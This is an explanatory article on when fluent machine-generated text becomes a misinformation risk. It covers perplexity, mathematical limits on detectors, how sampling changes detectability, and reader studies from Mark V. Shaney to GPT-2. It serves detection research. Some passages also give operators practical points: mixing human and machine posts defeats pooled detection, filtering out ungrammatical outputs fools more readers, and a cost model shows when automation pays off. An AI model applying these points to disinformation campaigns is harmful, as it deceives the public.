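# At What Fluency Does Machine-Generated Text Become a Misinformation Risk?

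## What fluency and misinformation risk mean

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. In February 2019 OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and phishing among the possible uses, and argued that such technologies were making disinformation campaigns cheaper.

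That argument starts with text that reads well and ends with people believing or doing something harmful, but several separate things have to happen in between.

### How a language model writes

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "This is preposterous!" into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous" (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. In a toy example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), four tokens are candidates to follow "So long and thanks for": "all" at 44%, "the" at 33%, "your" at 15% and "that" at 8%. To generate text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text.

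How a language model picks each token strongly affects the text it produces. If it always takes the most probable token, the writing is generic and repetitive. If it draws strictly in proportion to the probabilities, it sometimes picks one of the thousands of very unlikely tokens, which are individually rare but together common enough to produce strange sentences. Most systems therefore use a method in between. Temperature sampling shifts probability toward the likely tokens, top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely, and nucleus sampling draws from the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability.

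The main types of model differ in how much of the earlier text they can use. The oldest, the n-gram model, chooses the next word based on how often each word followed the previous one, two or three words in its training text. In *N-gram Language Models* (2025), an earlier chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin generated sentences from n-gram models trained on Shakespeare. The model that used single-word frequencies produced incoherent text. Two-word sequences made some sense locally, and three-word sequences began to sound like Shakespeare. Four-word sequences sounded too much like him because the model was copying the plays, in which "It cannot be" has only seven continuations. Longer sequences make n-gram text more fluent, but the training text soon contains too few examples of each one.

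A recurrent neural network (RNN) has no fixed window. It reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the old summary and the new word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *RNNs and LSTMs*). In principle, that summary can hold information from the start of the text. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaces the running summary with self-attention, which lets the model directly combine information from all the tokens in its context. That context can run to thousands of tokens or more. GPT-2 is a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and its developers trained it on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word.

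A model with only that training is a base model. A chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, starts as a base model and is then trained further, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses and then on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. To get a fake news story from a base model, someone has to write a plausible opening and see how the model continues it. They can ask a chat model for the story directly, though its developer may have trained it to refuse.

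### Measuring fluency

Fluency here means how closely generated text matches the grammar, coherence and style of human writing. Researchers usually approximate it by asking readers to judge the text or by measuring how well the model predicts each token of human-written text.

The second method needs a little arithmetic. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the surprise of that token is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token over the whole text, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

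H = −(1/N) × [log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ], where N is the number of tokens

perplexity = 2ᴴ

Suppose a model gives the words of "Polls close at eight" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in that order. The surprises are 3, 2, 1 and 2 bits. They add up to 8, so the cross-entropy is 2 bits per word and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, since their product is 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the average uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. If a worse model gives the first three words the same probabilities but gives "eight" only 1/64, the surprises add up to 12 bits, the average rises to 3, and the perplexity doubles to 8.

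Perplexity on real text varies widely between models. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only single-word frequencies had a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word cut that to 170, and using the previous two cut it to 109. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, OpenAI reported a perplexity of 18.34 for GPT-2, compared with a previous record of 39.14.

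Perplexity scores can only be interpreted alongside the text they were measured on. GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6 on one test set and 35.76 on another. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so models with different tokenizers are hard to compare. A more serious limitation is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts human writing, while readers see the model's own writing, which also depends on the sampling method. The same model can produce dull repetition under one method and good paragraphs under another, with no change in perplexity. Chang and Bergen report that models with better overall prediction also tend to do better on grammar tests when the comparison runs across model sizes, but that the relationship is unclear among models of the same size. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to large differences in fluency but a poor guide to small ones.

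### What fluency leaves out

In the polling hours example, if the polls close at eight, "Polls close at nine" is false, but a model may well give "nine" the same probability as "eight". The two sentences are equally fluent, and next-word training separates them only through what the training text happened to contain. Jurafsky and Martin point out that, in general, this training cannot enforce truth. GPT-2's samples, for example, sometimes described fires burning under water in good English. Four years later, Chang and Bergen surveyed more than 250 studies and found that text quality had risen dramatically with scale while factual errors persisted.

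Fluency is different from accuracy, and a fluent text may be true. Both differ from persuasiveness, which is whether a text changes readers' beliefs or actions, and from reach, which is the number of people who see it. A polished false essay misleads nobody if it sits on a website without visitors, but a misspelt message with the wrong election date could mislead most of the people who receive it if it comes from someone they trust.

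Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling hours produces misinformation, even if nobody intended to deceive. If someone who knows the hours are wrong posts them to keep voters at home, that person is spreading disinformation. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign to sway the opinions of a target audience. It may use true statements as well as false ones, for instance by posting real news from accounts set up to look like those of local citizens. Misinformation risk combines how likely machine-generated text is to mislead people with how much harm it does when it misleads them.

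### From fluency to harm

For OpenAI's worry to come true in full, a model has to write fluently and be cheap enough to be worth using. Someone has to get its text in front of readers, who have to take it for human writing and believe it. The readers have to do something harmful as a result, or at least hold a false belief that matters.

These links need not occur in order, and an operation can skip some of them. Readers may believe a text that they know a machine wrote. An operation that aims only to distract, by flooding a discussion with irrelevant posts, may not need good writing or readers who believe it. Musser (2023) makes this point in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* and adds that full automation might already be workable for such campaigns. Musser also stresses that writing is only part of the work. Running a network of fake accounts and finding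 the right channels can cost more than the content.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator posts 10,000 messages, each reaches 50 people, one reader in ten believes it, and one believer in a hundred acts on it. That makes 500,000 readings, 50,000 believers and 500 people who act. If better writing doubles the share who believe, 1,000 people act. If the platform finds the accounts early and each message reaches one person instead of 50, the original 500 falls to 10, or to 20 with the better writing. A model can therefore become much more fluent while limited reach, or another step, keeps the number of people who act low.

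Cost belongs in the chain because when a model is fluent only some of the time, someone has to discard its failures. OpenAI found that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. Nine months later, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models generally produced coherent text more reliably, but that getting convincing messages consistently, without much human oversight, was still difficult.

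### Smooth relations and thresholds

At each of these links, the effect of better models could take different shapes. In a smooth relation, each gain in model quality brings a similar change in the outcome, or one that grows or shrinks gradually. A threshold is a level of quality at which the outcome changes much faster than it does on either side. Suppose a developer builds six versions of a model, each better than the last by the same amount, and measures what share of readers take its articles for human writing. Here are two invented results:

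| Version | Smooth | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% |
| 3 | 26% | 12% |
| 4 | 34% | 48% |
| 5 | 42% | 49% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |

Both columns begin at 10% and end at 50%, so testing only the first and last versions could not tell them apart. A straight-line forecast from the first three versions would correctly give 50% for version 6 in the smooth case, but in the threshold case it would give 15% instead of 50%.

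The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure fluency. If cross-entropy falls in equal steps from 4 bits to 3, 2 and 1, perplexity falls in shrinking steps, from 16 to 8, 4 and 2. A curve can be steep even when the model improves gradually. Suppose a ten-sentence article works only if every sentence does, and sentences fail independently. If 80% of sentences work, about 11% of articles do. That rises to 35% of articles when 90% of sentences work, and to 90% when 99% do.

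A third case involves no steep curve anywhere. Musser compares an operator who pays people to write posts with one who pays them to check a model's drafts and keep the good ones. Let α be how many times faster a person can obtain and check a draft than write a post, and let *p*, the usable-output rate, be the share of drafts worth posting. Computing costs are small next to wages, so the machine is cheaper roughly when

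α × *p* > 1

If a worker can write 10 posts an hour or check 50 machine-written drafts, α is 5 and the model breaks even when 20% of its drafts are usable. At 10%, checking drafts yields 5 posts an hour, so writing by hand is faster. Both methods yield 10 posts at 20%, and checking drafts yields 15 at 30%. The output from checking rises linearly with the share of usable drafts, but an operator who cares only about cost will switch from writing every post by hand to using the model for all of them once that share passes 20%.

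The operator's choice of method changes abruptly at the break-even rate, but the amount of disinformation need not. Just past that rate, an hour's wages still buy about 10 posts, though a model now writes them. The model's cost advantage then grows gradually, until at 40% the cost per post has halved. Operators also differ. Musser allows α to lie anywhere between 2 and 10, which puts the break-even rate anywhere between 50% and 10%. As models improve, the operators with the fastest reviewers would switch first and others would follow, so across many campaigns the individual switches could look like a gradual change.

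## How fluency and length limit the detection of machine text

Machine text passes as human only if neither readers nor software can recognise it. Software is the harder test because it can count small differences in word choice that no reader would notice. Those differences shrink as models improve, so text might become so fluent that no detector works. In *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) calculated how well the best possible detector could do against a model with a given cross-entropy.

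### Detection as a test between two sources

Human text has a probability distribution P over all possible passages, and the model's text has a distribution Q. A detector classifies a passage of n tokens as human or machine text. A false alarm is human text labelled as machine text, and a miss is machine text labelled as human. A detector that flags everything never misses, so Varshney and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate (at 5%, say) and asked how low the miss rate could go.

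The best rule compares the passage's two probabilities and flags it if the ratio P/Q is too low. On human text, the natural logarithm of that ratio grows by an average of D per token, where

D = H(P,Q) − H(P)

H(P,Q) is the model's cross-entropy on human text. H(P) is the entropy of human writing, the surprise that would remain even for a perfect model because people do not write predictably. D, the model's excess cross-entropy, is zero only if the model matches human text exactly. D is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

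In a long human passage the average settles near D, so the ratio P/Q is close to e^(nD). To keep false alarms rare, a detector has to pass texts with ratios of that size. Each of these texts is about e^(nD) times less likely to come from the model than from a person. Their probabilities under P add up to at most 1, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at most about e^(−nD). Those texts are the misses:

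miss rate ≈ e^(−nD)

If D is 0.01, every extra 230 tokens divides the miss rate by ten. If D is 0.001, the same reduction takes 2,300 tokens. The formula describes how quickly misses become rare as texts grow long. It ignores factors that change more slowly with length, so it can be far off for short texts.

By this formula, a model with lower perplexity is harder to detect. But nobody knows H(P), so perplexity scores give only the difference in D between two models. GPT-2 more than halved the record perplexity on WikiText-2, so its excess cross-entropy there was about 0.76 nats per token lower than the previous best model's, but how much excess remained is unknown.

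The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, or at least that the text is ergodic, meaning that the statistics of one long enough passage match those of the whole language. Real writing doesn't exactly meet either assumption, but later proofs rely on weaker ones. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) devised tests of whether a known model wrote a text, and proved that both error rates fall exponentially with length even when each token depends on all the earlier ones. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) proved without assuming ergodicity that the average surprise of a long machine text, measured by the model that wrote it, settles at a value determined by the model's own probabilities. In their experiments with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens were enough to distinguish the model's text from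 a magazine article.

The assumption that the detector knows both P and Q is harder to meet. A detector's builder can sample a model as often as necessary, but *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that human writing is not one known distribution.

### Why short posts are harder

Many posts on social media run to a few dozen tokens, where the exponential formula is least reliable. A different calculation covers them. Suppose human and machine texts are equally common. The best possible accuracy then depends on the total variation between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts:

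best accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) combines this with Pinsker's inequality, which limits how large the total variation can be for a given excess cross-entropy. Over n tokens the excess adds up to nD, so

best accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × √(nD/2)

For a 40-token post and a D of 0.01, nD is 0.4 and the square root of nD/2 is about 0.45, so no detector can be right more than about 72% of the time. The table gives the corresponding limits for other lengths and for three invented values of D.

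| Length | D = 0.01 | D = 0.001 | D = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 72% | 57% | 52% |
| 200 tokens | no limit | 66% | 55% |
| 500 tokens | no limit | 75% | 58% |
| 4,000 tokens | no limit | no limit | 72% |

"No limit" means that the inequality gives 100% or more and so rules nothing out. This happens whenever nD exceeds 2. Another standard inequality still applies there, under which the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least ½e^(−nD). For 500 tokens at a D of 0.01, that minimum is about 0.3%, which is low enough to allow a nearly perfect detector.

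72% appears twice because 40 × 0.01 and 4,000 × 0.0001 are both 0.4. The ceiling depends on the product of length and excess cross-entropy, so no single level of fluency makes all text undetectable. A model's text can be undetectable in single posts but detectable in a long article. The ceiling also falls gradually as models improve. It drops below 75% once D falls below 0.0125 for a 40-token post, but for a 500-token article D must fall below 0.001.

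This weakens a well-known argument that detection must fail as models improve. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues derived a ceiling on detector performance from the total variation between human and machine text, and concluded that good detection is impossible when that variation is small. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that total variation grows with the amount of text. It gives the example of a Twitter account, where one post may reveal little but a detector can pool all the posts. At a D of 0.001, a hundred 40-token posts provide 4,000 tokens, enough that the ceiling no longer limits detection. Pooling works only if the posts share a source, so an operator can make it less effective by mixing human and machine posts.

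A weak detector can still be useful across a whole network of accounts. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and ran its output through GROVER, a model that can both write fake news and detect it. GROVER missed most of the machine-written texts but almost never flagged human ones. Solaiman and colleagues note that flagging even one or two percent of an actor's output is grounds for suspicion. For example, a hypothetical detector that flags 2% of machine posts and 0.1% of human posts would flag about 20 of 1,000 posts from an automated network and about one of 1,000 from real people.

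### How sampling changes the output

So far Q has been the model's own distribution, the one that perplexity measures. Most systems change it before they draw a token. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature T below 1 shifts probability towards likely tokens and a T above 1 shifts it towards unlikely ones. Top-k and nucleus sampling give the tokens they exclude a probability of zero and rescale the rest. The table applies each rule to the four candidates that followed "So long and thanks for" in Jurafsky and Martin's toy example.

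| Token | Model's own | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 44% | 58% | 57% | 48% |
| the | 33% | 33% | 43% | 36% |
| your | 15% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| that | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Ideal detectors benefit greatly when sampling gives some tokens zero probability. Suppose nucleus sampling excludes, at every step, tokens that people would choose 8% of the time. About 96% of human passages of 40 tokens would then contain at least one excluded token. A detector with access to the model, the prompt and the sampling rule could flag every passage that contained none. It would catch all the machine text and wrongly flag fewer than 4% of human passages, however low the model's perplexity was.

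Developers truncate the sampling distribution because untruncated output reads badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 generate 5,000 passages with each of several sampling methods, then measured the same model's perplexity on them. Human text scored 12.38. Plain sampling from the model's own distribution scored 22.73, because the model too often picked unlikely words and then had to continue from them. Top-k sampling with k at 40 scored 6.88, much more predictable than human writing. Nucleus sampling at 95% came closest to human text, at 13.13. Even when the average perplexity matches, detectors can use the remaining differences in individual words.

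In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) found that the 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of the text GPT-2 produced with top-k sampling. Human writing takes at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. Detectors they trained on top-k text were more than 80% accurate with 16 tokens. On text from nucleus or plain sampling, accuracy started near chance at 55% and reached about 81% at 192 tokens. Human raters, by contrast, found top-k text the hardest to spot.

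### What the GPT-2 detectors found

OpenAI's work on GPT-2 allows a test of the theory across model sizes. OpenAI researchers Clark, Radford and Wu trained a simple classifier using only the frequencies of words and adjacent word pairs. Half the texts were human-written, so guessing would score 50%.

| GPT-2 size (parameters) | Plain sampling (temperature 1) | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
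| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Text from larger GPT-2 models was harder to detect, as the theory predicts. On plain samples, nearly all of the drop in detection accuracy came between the second and third model sizes. Accuracy on top-k samples fell by less than a point over the same step, so the drop on plain samples does not show that GPT-2's text in general became hard to detect at the third size.

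A stronger detector also recovered most of the lost accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues further trained RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions and is not designed to write it, to tell GPT-2's output from human web pages. It identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 95% accuracy. The simple classifier reached only 74% largely because it counted words and word pairs, which missed much of the evidence in the text.

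As expected, detectors also did better on longer texts. The RoBERTa detector's accuracy passed 90% at about 100 tokens, or 70 English words. Clark and colleagues found that their simple classifier did about 15% worse on texts of 500 characters. Newer detectors of chat-model text also improve with length. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three of them with false alarms held at 5%, and the best caught 10.5% of machine passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200.

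Pinsker's inequality also gives the smallest gap between machine and human text that could explain a detector's accuracy. An accuracy of 90% at 100 tokens requires nD to be at least 1.28, so GPT-2's output must have differed from human web text by at least 0.013 nats per token. This minimum is about half a percent of the 2.5 nats per token that corresponds to Holtzman and colleagues' perplexity of 12.38 for human text. The true gap may well have been larger, since RoBERTa was not an ideal detector.

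The detector's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. When Solaiman and colleagues trained it only on top-k text from the largest GPT-2, it was about 99% accurate on other top-k text and about 50% accurate on plain samples. Training it on nucleus samples from the same model gave at least 94% accuracy on all three sampling methods.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, repeated this kind of test with 37 sampling settings on a newer base model, Llama-3.2-3B. One of their detectors, Binoculars, needs no training examples and flags text that is unusually predictable to two related language models. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. Binoculars scored 0.998 on nucleus sampling at 70% and 0.02 at a temperature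 of 1.1. At that temperature, it still separated the two kinds of text but in the wrong order, because the machine texts were so unpredictable that it almost always ranked them as more human than the human texts. A classifier trained on a mixture of all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each of them. When the researchers replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source, the classifier's accuracy fell to 72%.

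### Where the theory stops

The formulas describe the best possible detector, but using a better language model does not automatically improve a real one. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models of different sizes recognise ChatGPT's writing. A model with 125 million parameters reached an AUROC of 0.81, while one from the same family with 6.7 billion parameters reached 0.58. Human readers are even further from the best possible detector because they cannot calculate how likely a person or a model is to produce a given passage. A text can therefore fool nearly everyone who reads it and still be easy for software to identify.

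The link between quality and D does not hold for chat models, which can seem more fluent to readers than their base models and still be easier for software to detect. The training that turns a base model into a chat model rewards answers that people prefer, and these can be clearer and more polished than what people usually write. *SurfacePrint* (2026) compared base and chat versions of five model families using a detector based on typographic habits. The average AUROC was 0.771 for the base versions and 0.917 for the chat versions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) likewise found that detectors flagged chat models more often than base models when both continued the same human-written openings. Base models can also be detected. A detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), trained on output from the models in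 its test, was 97.3% accurate on a base model and reached 100% on some versions with further training.

Even an ideal detector identifies only whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It would flag a machine-written notice with the correct polling hours and pass a human-written notice with the wrong ones.

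## What readers could tell from n-gram generators to GPT-2

Readers notice bad grammar, repetition and nonsense, and a generator makes fewer of these mistakes when it takes more of the earlier text into account. Claude Shannon demonstrated this by hand, using books, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

### Shannon's approximations to English

Shannon's approximations are n-gram models, numbered by order. A first-order word model uses only the frequencies of single words, and each higher order takes one more of the preceding words into account. Suppose the only English available is this invented text of 21 words:

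"The council closed the road before the vote. The vote on the budget failed. The mayor said the budget was late."

| Model | What it takes into account | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Nothing | road the the late budget vote the said closed the |
| Second-order | The previous word | The vote on the mayor said the budget failed. |
| Third-order | The previous two words | The vote on the budget was late. |

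A third of the words in the text are "the", so about one pair in nine from the first-order model will be "the the". The second-order model never produces that pair, because "the" never follows "the" in the text. Its sentence goes wrong because "the mayor" has to both end "the vote on the mayor" and begin "the mayor said the budget failed". Each phrase is fine separately, but the model picks "said" based only on "mayor", so the earlier mention of the vote has no effect on the choice.

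The third-order sentence is good English but false, since in the original the vote failed and the mayor complained that the budget was late.

To build his second-order text, Shannon opened a book at random and copied out a word, turned to another page, read until he found the same word again, and copied out the word that followed it. He found that his samples stayed coherent over about twice the range the model took into account. He thought one ten-word stretch, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", was quite reasonable. He stopped there because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of work.

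Shannon's rule of thumb may explain why weak generators do better with short texts. A headline may fit within the length over which a simple model stays coherent, but an article is many times longer than that.

### Weak generators that fooled people

In 1984 a program began posting under the name Mark V. Shaney in net.singles, a group on Usenet, the network of public discussion boards that predated the web. Rob Pike designed it with Bruce Ellis, using code by Don Mitchell. The name is a pun on "Markov chain", a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The program was a third-order word model, which listed every three-word sequence in the group's earlier posts and used the list to write new posts. One post went from that year's presidential election to the price of steamed dumplings.

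Dewdney (1989), in *A potpourri of programmed prose and prosody*, reported that serious users suspected satire and wanted someone to shut Shaney down, while others asked whether Shaney was a secret artificial intelligence project. Dewdney thought a few may have taken the posts for the work of a real and deeply troubled person. Pike (2025), in *Mark V Shaney*, recalled that when some net.singles members arranged a dinner at a conference, someone asked whether Shaney was attending the conference and would like to join them.

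Shaney's posts could run to several paragraphs, so brevity doesn't explain why some readers took them for a person's. Readers could see the mistakes but could put them down to an eccentric poster, since Usenet had plenty. The program also drew its words from the group's own conversations, which kept it roughly on topic. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody counted how many readers the program fooled.

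Even scientific publishers have accepted machine-generated nonsense. In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that writes nonsense computer science papers with graphs and references. It inserts random technical terms into sentence patterns that its makers wrote by hand, and does not use a language model. Each sentence is grammatical, but the paper as a whole means nothing. A conference accepted one of these papers that year without reviewing it. Others later used what had begun as a joke to pad their publication lists. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 papers after Cyril Labbé, a French computer scientist, traced them to SCIgen.

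A computer scientist who carefully read a page of any of these papers would have noticed that it was fake. Non-specialists would have found this harder because real papers are also full of stock phrases and unfamiliar terms, so they could easily blame their own ignorance for their confusion. But the papers were published mainly because nobody responsible for reading them did so properly.

Agencies that run public consultations have even less capacity for careful reading. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and received about 22 million. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) cites the fake comments opposing net neutrality as a rare but prominent case of large-scale malicious machine text, and describes the system behind them as simple. The data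 scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments that came from a single template, in which a program had swapped in different wordings for each phrase. A template with ten slots and four wordings for each can produce 4¹⁰ comments, which is more than a million.

Someone who read just one of those comments would have found nothing wrong with it, since a person had written every phrase. Stock wording would not have looked suspicious either, because genuine campaigns also ask supporters to send form letters. The pattern showed only when an analyst compared comments.

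These generators differed in fluency. SCIgen and the comment template produced fluent text because people had written their patterns, while Shaney's was barely fluent. Each was used in a setting where readers excused the mistakes, skipped the text or saw too little of it to notice anything wrong.

### Restaurant reviews written by an RNN

Unlike templates, RNNs can produce sentences that nobody planned, but in the 2010s their longer texts still lost coherence. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, argued that this hardly mattered for online reviews, which are short and keep to a few subjects such as food and service.

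They trained an RNN on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews, which took about three days on one graphics card. The model wrote one character at a time and nothing controlled which dishes it mentioned, so it might praise the sushi at an Italian restaurant. A second program therefore replaced food words with words from reviews of the target restaurant or similar ones.

To test whether people could spot the generated reviews, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Each worker saw a description of a restaurant and 20 reviews, and marked the ones that seemed fake. The RNN had written between zero and five of the 20. On average it had written 12.5% of them, close to the share of reviews in the researchers' data that Yelp had filtered out as suspect. The researchers collected 600 responses across 40 restaurants and five temperature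 settings, and discarded six from workers who didn't mark a string of random characters as fake.

At a temperature of 0.7, the best setting for the attacker, workers caught 16.2% of the machine-written reviews. Only 40.6% of the reviews they marked as fake were actually fake.

The workers did better than chance, despite those low figures. An average survey had 2.5 machine-written reviews and 17.5 human ones. Workers caught 16.2% of the machine-written reviews, or about 0.4 per survey. Since these made up 40.6% of everything they marked, they marked about one review per survey in total, 0.4 machine-written and 0.6 human. They therefore flagged 16% of the fakes and only about 3% of the real reviews. They could tell the two apart to some extent but were very reluctant to call anything fake, which is sensible when most reviews are real.

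Readers detected the RNN's reviews by their repetition far more often than by their errors, though the researchers had expected them to catch both. At a temperature of 0.1, the RNN repeated itself, and one sample used "always great" three times in three lines. At 1.0, it made spelling mistakes and odd claims, such as that a burger was so delicious "that I didn't spell it". Real reviewers also misspell things and write "Omgggg", so the mistakes that an RNN tends to make at higher temperatures stand out less in reviews.

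In a second survey, covering 80 restaurants with five workers each, the workers also rated the usefulness of each review they believed was real. Machine-written reviews averaged 3.15 out of 5 and human ones 3.28. The comparison excludes reviews the workers marked as fake, so it slightly favors the RNN.

Two years later, GPT-2-era models let researchers drop the word-replacement step. The method in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) starts from a whole genuine review, generates many new ones from it and filters out those with a different sentiment. According to Ippolito and colleagues, readers found the results as fluent as reviews written by people.

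### Readers looking for GPT-2

Ippolito and colleagues used general web text instead of reviews, which covers any subject and gives a model less of a formula to follow. Raters first saw 16 tokens of a passage and said whether a person or a machine had "definitely" or "possibly" written it. They then saw more of the passage in steps, up to 192 tokens (a long paragraph), and could change their answer each time. People wrote half the passages. The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 generated the rest, with equal numbers from top-k, nucleus and plain sampling.

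Mechanical Turk workers scored around 50% even on the full passages, no better than guessing. When they were sure of their answer, they answered "human" more than 70% of the time. The researchers then walked university students through ten examples as a group before testing them, and the students scored 71.4% on the full passages.

Preparation probably explains some of that gap, but the paid workers may also have read less carefully. The researchers had hidden instructions in some passages telling raters which answer to choose, and students followed them 92% of the time, compared with 83% for paid workers. Scores also varied widely among the students, from 58% to 85% for those who judged at least 30 full passages.

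Any two student raters agreed on only 59% of passages. Two raters who are each right 71% of the time would agree about that often if their mistakes were unrelated (0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.59). If the mistakes are unrelated, the majority view of three such raters would be right about 80% of the time.

Raters did better with more text. After 16 tokens their most common answer was "possibly human", and most mistakes at short lengths came from mistaking machine text for human text. Raters took longer to decide on "machine" than on "human", presumably because one false or contradictory statement can be enough to expose a passage, but they have to reach it first. One passage was recognizable as machine text because it described Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital. Raters also wrongly suspected human passages, often because stray formatting from the original web page made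 them look garbled.

The researchers compared the students with a detector based on BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa:

| Sampling method | Students, 192 tokens | BERT detector, 192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, 96% | 77% | 81% |
| Plain | 71% | 79% |

People notice strange statements, which top-k sampling makes rarer, but miss the overused common words that software can use to detect its text. The students judged fewer than 90 machine-written passages for each method, so the difference between 77% and 71% may be due to chance, and the researchers treat text from nucleus and plain sampling as equally hard for people to detect.

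Shorter texts give readers almost no clues. In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers*, Maronikolakis, Schutze and Stevenson (2020) trained GPT-2 further on Australian Broadcasting Corporation headlines and used it to generate new ones about seven words long. They asked 124 students and staff at the University of Sheffield to tell these from real headlines. Of 3,435 answers, 50.4% were correct. Participants recognised 47.8% of the generated headlines and 55.9% of the real ones.

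The average was near 50%, but results varied widely between headlines. Five of the 45 generated headlines, including "Police Crack Down On Driving Offences", each fooled more than 80% of participants. More than 80% correctly identified each of seven others, most of which had grammatical faults. "Violence Restricting Rescue Of Australian", for example, is missing its last noun. An operator who threw out the ungrammatical headlines would have fooled people at a much higher rate than the average.

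### Giving readers a visual aid

Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR to show readers machine text's overuse of likely words, which they otherwise miss. It runs a passage through a language model and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and everything else purple. In their tests, human texts used red and purple words, those outside GPT-2's top 100, about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did.

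They tested it on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student had 90 seconds to judge five texts without the colours, then saw a short tutorial and judged five more with them. Each set contained two texts by GPT-2, two from the *New York Times*, and one by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated system for reporting local sports results and elections for governor. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

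Machines wrote three of every five texts, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%, better than the group managed without GLTR. All the students used GLTR in the second round, so practice and the tutorial may explain part of their improvement. The GPT-2 texts were also generated at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the words that GLTR colours green and so may have made these texts easier to detect with the tool.

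Ippolito and colleagues later fed GLTR-style rank counts to a simple classifier and got only 52% to 53% accuracy on their own passages. They suspect GLTR's original tests were easier because the human texts came from children's books, newspapers and scientific abstracts, which differ from GPT-2's writing in other ways besides who wrote them. Their own human passages resembled the web pages GPT-2 had learned from.

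Without the colours, the students took 68.6% of Heliograf's stories for real and 51.4% of GPT-2's. Heliograf fills in templates with real results, so its sentences are as sound as the ones its developers wrote, and its subjects leave little room for nonsense. A less capable generator on a narrow subject can therefore pass as human more often than a far more capable one that writes freely. After using the tool, the students noticed that Heliograf's sentences all had similar structures, and that GPT-2 kept repeating a character's name where a person would have written "he".

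### Comments and propaganda

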